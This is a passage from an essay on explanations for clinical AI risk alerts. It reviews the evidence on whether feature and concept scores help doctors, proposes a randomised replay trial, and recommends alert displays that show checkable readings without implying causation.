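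The dispute is partly about whether explanations help doctors reject wrong predictions. If they did, they would be useful even without a guarantee that each one was right, but experiments have so far found little evidence that they do. Validation is not enough either, because a model that performs well on average can still fail for a particular patient. The doctor then needs some way to notice the failure, and the patient's actual readings are a better check than the explanation's scores.

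### The comparison that nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared occlusion or gradients with concept scores for a live, continuously updated prediction. Four clinicians compared the learned patterns of Yeo and colleagues with integrated gradients, but they gave preferences about past cases and made no treatment decisions. Lundberg and colleagues studied a risk prediction that updates during surgery, but they used recordings and only one type of explanation.

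*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians estimated the risk of acute kidney injury after surgery with or without a model's predictions. Comparing these two groups can show whether the model helps, but not which explanation should accompany its predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials as a critical gap.

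A useful experiment could replay admissions hour by hour and randomly assign doctors to see the risk alone, with feature scores, with concept scores, or with both. The admissions would need to include many false alarms and cases in which an earlier drug matters. The main outcomes would be whether doctors stop a harmful drug in time and whether they dismiss false alarms, with trust and preference measured separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends adding a condition that also shows the model's uncertainty.

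### What to show at an alert

Until such a trial exists, the safest display adds facts that a doctor can check. With each alert, it should show the risk, the period it covers, the change since the doctor last looked, and the share of similar alerts that proved correct. It should also show the few readings that matter most to the prediction, with their values, times, normal ranges and recent trends, and any earlier events that still affect the risk, such as a drug given the day before. If the model responded to a test being ordered, the display should distinguish the order from the result.

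Clinicians should see a concept score only if it has passed the tests for confounding and for influence on the prediction. Its label should describe how the researchers defined the concept, for example "resembles patients who developed AKI after an NSAID", rather than "kidney damage from an NSAID", which is a diagnosis that the score can't support.

Where time allows, the doctor could record her own assessment before seeing the model's. Xu and colleagues recommend this because people tended to defer more when they saw the AI's answer first, though the evidence is modest. Among the primary care doctors with written rationales, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points, or about four people, when the AI's answer came first. The order made no difference to final accuracy overall.

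The display should not present a feature with a high score as a cause or a target for treatment. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a sepsis alert that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor, where a doctor may be tempted to infer a causal explanation. The hypoxaemia model's predicted risk rose at high levels of inspired oxygen, possibly because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already doing badly. A doctor who took that score as advice might turn the oxygen down, which could harm the patient.

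For the patient in the two-unit network, an alert at hour 4 could show that the risk is 66%, up from 27% at hour 1, that creatinine is high and rising, and that the patient received a kidney-toxic drug three hours ago. It could add that the model's estimate would have been 49% without that dose in the record. It should not state that the drug caused the rise in creatinine, or that withholding the next dose would lower the patient's risk to 49%.
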